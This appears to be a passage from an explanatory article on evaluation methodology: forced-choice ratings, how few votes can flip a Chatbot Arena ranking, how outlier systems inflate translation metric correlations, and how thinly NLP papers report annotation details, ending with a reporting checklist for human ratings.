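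If a team has only forced-choice ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full split of answers instead of the majority. The measure that worked best, a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalises a judge for rarely giving an answer that many people gave. It was close to the response-set measure until the assumed rate reached 20% to 30%. A team using it would still choose B in the example, where the two splits are identical.

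The main weakness is in the second step, where the researchers did not have people's response sets and constructed them from assumed rates, using the range they had measured in AI judges. People may have fewer doubts than the assumed rates imply, or different ones. The experiment therefore shows how much damage forced choice could do, but a team needs its own paired ratings to find out how much it does in practice.

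The results also depend on how the experiment defined the right decision. It used response sets, which favors measures based on response sets. A company that wants to block only what most people would call toxic if forced to choose one answer should prefer Judge B.

An easier remedy for many tasks is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend. Raters who accept both answers then have one correct way to say so. Raters still need a separate "cannot rate" option for items they can't judge.

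### How a few votes can decide a ranking

Test results are often presented as a ranking, and the order at the top can depend on very few ratings. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes (3 in every 100,000) could change the top chatbot on Chatbot Arena.

This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose a site has 100,000 votes, but only 1,000 of them compare its two best chatbots, and the leader has won 501 to 499. Removing three of the leader's wins puts the other one ahead. (The real ranking also uses votes against other chatbots, so the calculation is more complicated.)

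Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues used a shortcut:

1. Take two chatbots with close scores, one inside the top group and one outside it.
2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote counted slightly less. This is the same idea as the influence functions that trace a reward model's faults to single training pairs.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen limit.
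4. Recalculate all the scores exactly, and check whether the two have changed places.
5. If they haven't, try the next closest pair.

The last calculation is exact, so any change it finds is real, but the shortcut may miss some sets of votes that would change the ranking. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

Most of the rankings tested were similarly fragile, but MT-bench was notably more robust, probably because it uses expert raters and carefully written prompts. Rankings based on AI judges were as fragile overall as those based on people.

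The three votes weren't necessarily wrong. Huang and colleagues report that the two responses in the influential comparisons tended to be similar, so many of these votes may have been close calls. The ranking as a whole isn't necessarily arbitrary either. In the example, 501 to 499 is practically a tie, and an ordinary margin of error would show that too.

The test is more useful for checking how a ranking depends on data cleaning, because a filter doesn't remove votes at random. A lead of 540 to 460 is too large to attribute to chance, but it would disappear if a filter removed 81 of the leader's wins and none of its losses. That could happen if the leader's answers were long and a rule for detecting careless raters mostly caught people who like long answers. A team should therefore recalculate the ranking under each reasonable filtering rule. It can also read the most influential votes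 to see whether the pairs were ratable.

### Outlier systems in translation tests

An outlier can also be a whole system. Translation researchers judge an automatic quality measure by how well its scores for different translation systems correlate with human scores. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that one or two very poor systems can greatly inflate this correlation.

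Here is an invented example with five systems:

| System | Human score | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 32 |
| 2 | 71 | 30 |
| 3 | 72 | 33 |
| 4 | 73 | 31 |
| 5 | 40 | 15 |

The correlation across all five systems is 0.99, which looks almost perfect, but it falls to zero without System 5. Developers can use the automatic measure to identify a terrible system, but not to tell which of the four good ones is best, which is usually what they want to know.

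Mathur and colleagues proposed removing outlier systems before calculating the correlation. Their rule measures how far each system's human score is from the median, using the same scaled distance that can identify careless raters, and removes any system with a distance above 2.5. System 5 has a distance of about 21, so the rule removes it.

The organisers of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems and quality measures, began to report correlations without outliers. They later adopted pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the automatic measure puts in the same order as people do. Pairwise accuracy is less sensitive than correlation to how bad the worst system is, but including that system can still raise it. In the example, it rises from 50% for the four good systems to 70% for all five, because every comparison with System 5 is easy. A newer version, soft pairwise accuracy,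 also accounts for how certain each ordering is.

The same problem can arise when a team validates an AI judge for chatbots. If the test includes one very weak chatbot, or many pairs in which one response is gibberish, almost any judge will look reliable. The team can avoid this by reporting the judge's accuracy separately for close and clear comparisons.

### How much researchers report now

Readers can check for these problems only if researchers describe how they collected and filtered the ratings. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) covers 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers from major language-processing conferences and one journal between 2018 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to extract the details of each task, after checking on 72 tasks that its answers matched agreed answers about as closely as two people's answers matched each other.

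| Detail | Share of tasks that reported it |
|---|---|
| How the team recruited raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Rating guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training for raters | 18.7% |

Papers usually report who the raters were and how much they rated, but much less often what the raters had to do or how they prepared. Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021 and more slowly after that. Papers that used ratings to evaluate a model consistently gave less detail than papers that built a dataset. Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human ratings, and these may describe the rating process more fully than most.

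The 26 details they looked for did not include the number of "cannot rate" answers, so there is no comparable figure for how often papers report it. The closest detail was whether a team filtered the ratings afterwards. When two people checked the same paper for this, their answers matched 66% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.19. Many papers evidently describe filtering so vaguely that careful readers can't tell whether it happened.

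### A reporting list

A paper or dataset page that uses human ratings should include the following:

1. **"Cannot rate" answers, by reason.** Give the number of answers and the number of items they affect, and keep them separate from ties and blanks. Break the counts down by topic and language.
2. **Agreement before and after filtering.** State each rule and how many ratings, items and raters it removed. The first figure is the better guide to how hard the task was.
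3. **Results with and without the excluded items.** If those items have no labels, give the lowest and highest scores possible on the full test.
4. **The faulty items that remain.** Check a random sample by hand, report the error rate with its margin of error, and estimate the highest score that a perfect model could expect.
5. **How fragile the ranking is.** Show margins of error, treat systems as tied when the data can't separate them, and say whether another reasonable filter would change the order.
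6. **The checks on any AI judge.** Name the exact model and prompt, say whether it could abstain and how often it did, and describe how people gave the ratings used to validate it.
7. **The raw ratings.** Release every rating with an anonymous rater code, including "cannot rate" answers and the ratings of excluded items.

The first three take very little work if the team has stored the answers properly. Releasing raw ratings takes more care, because a rater's answers and background details may together reveal who they are. The team should ask for raters' consent at the start and leave out personal details that nobody needs.

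Raw ratings are also the only item on the list that lets others correct a filtering mistake. When Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree, they could include the HelpSteer2 items that NVIDIA had filtered out, because those ratings still existed.
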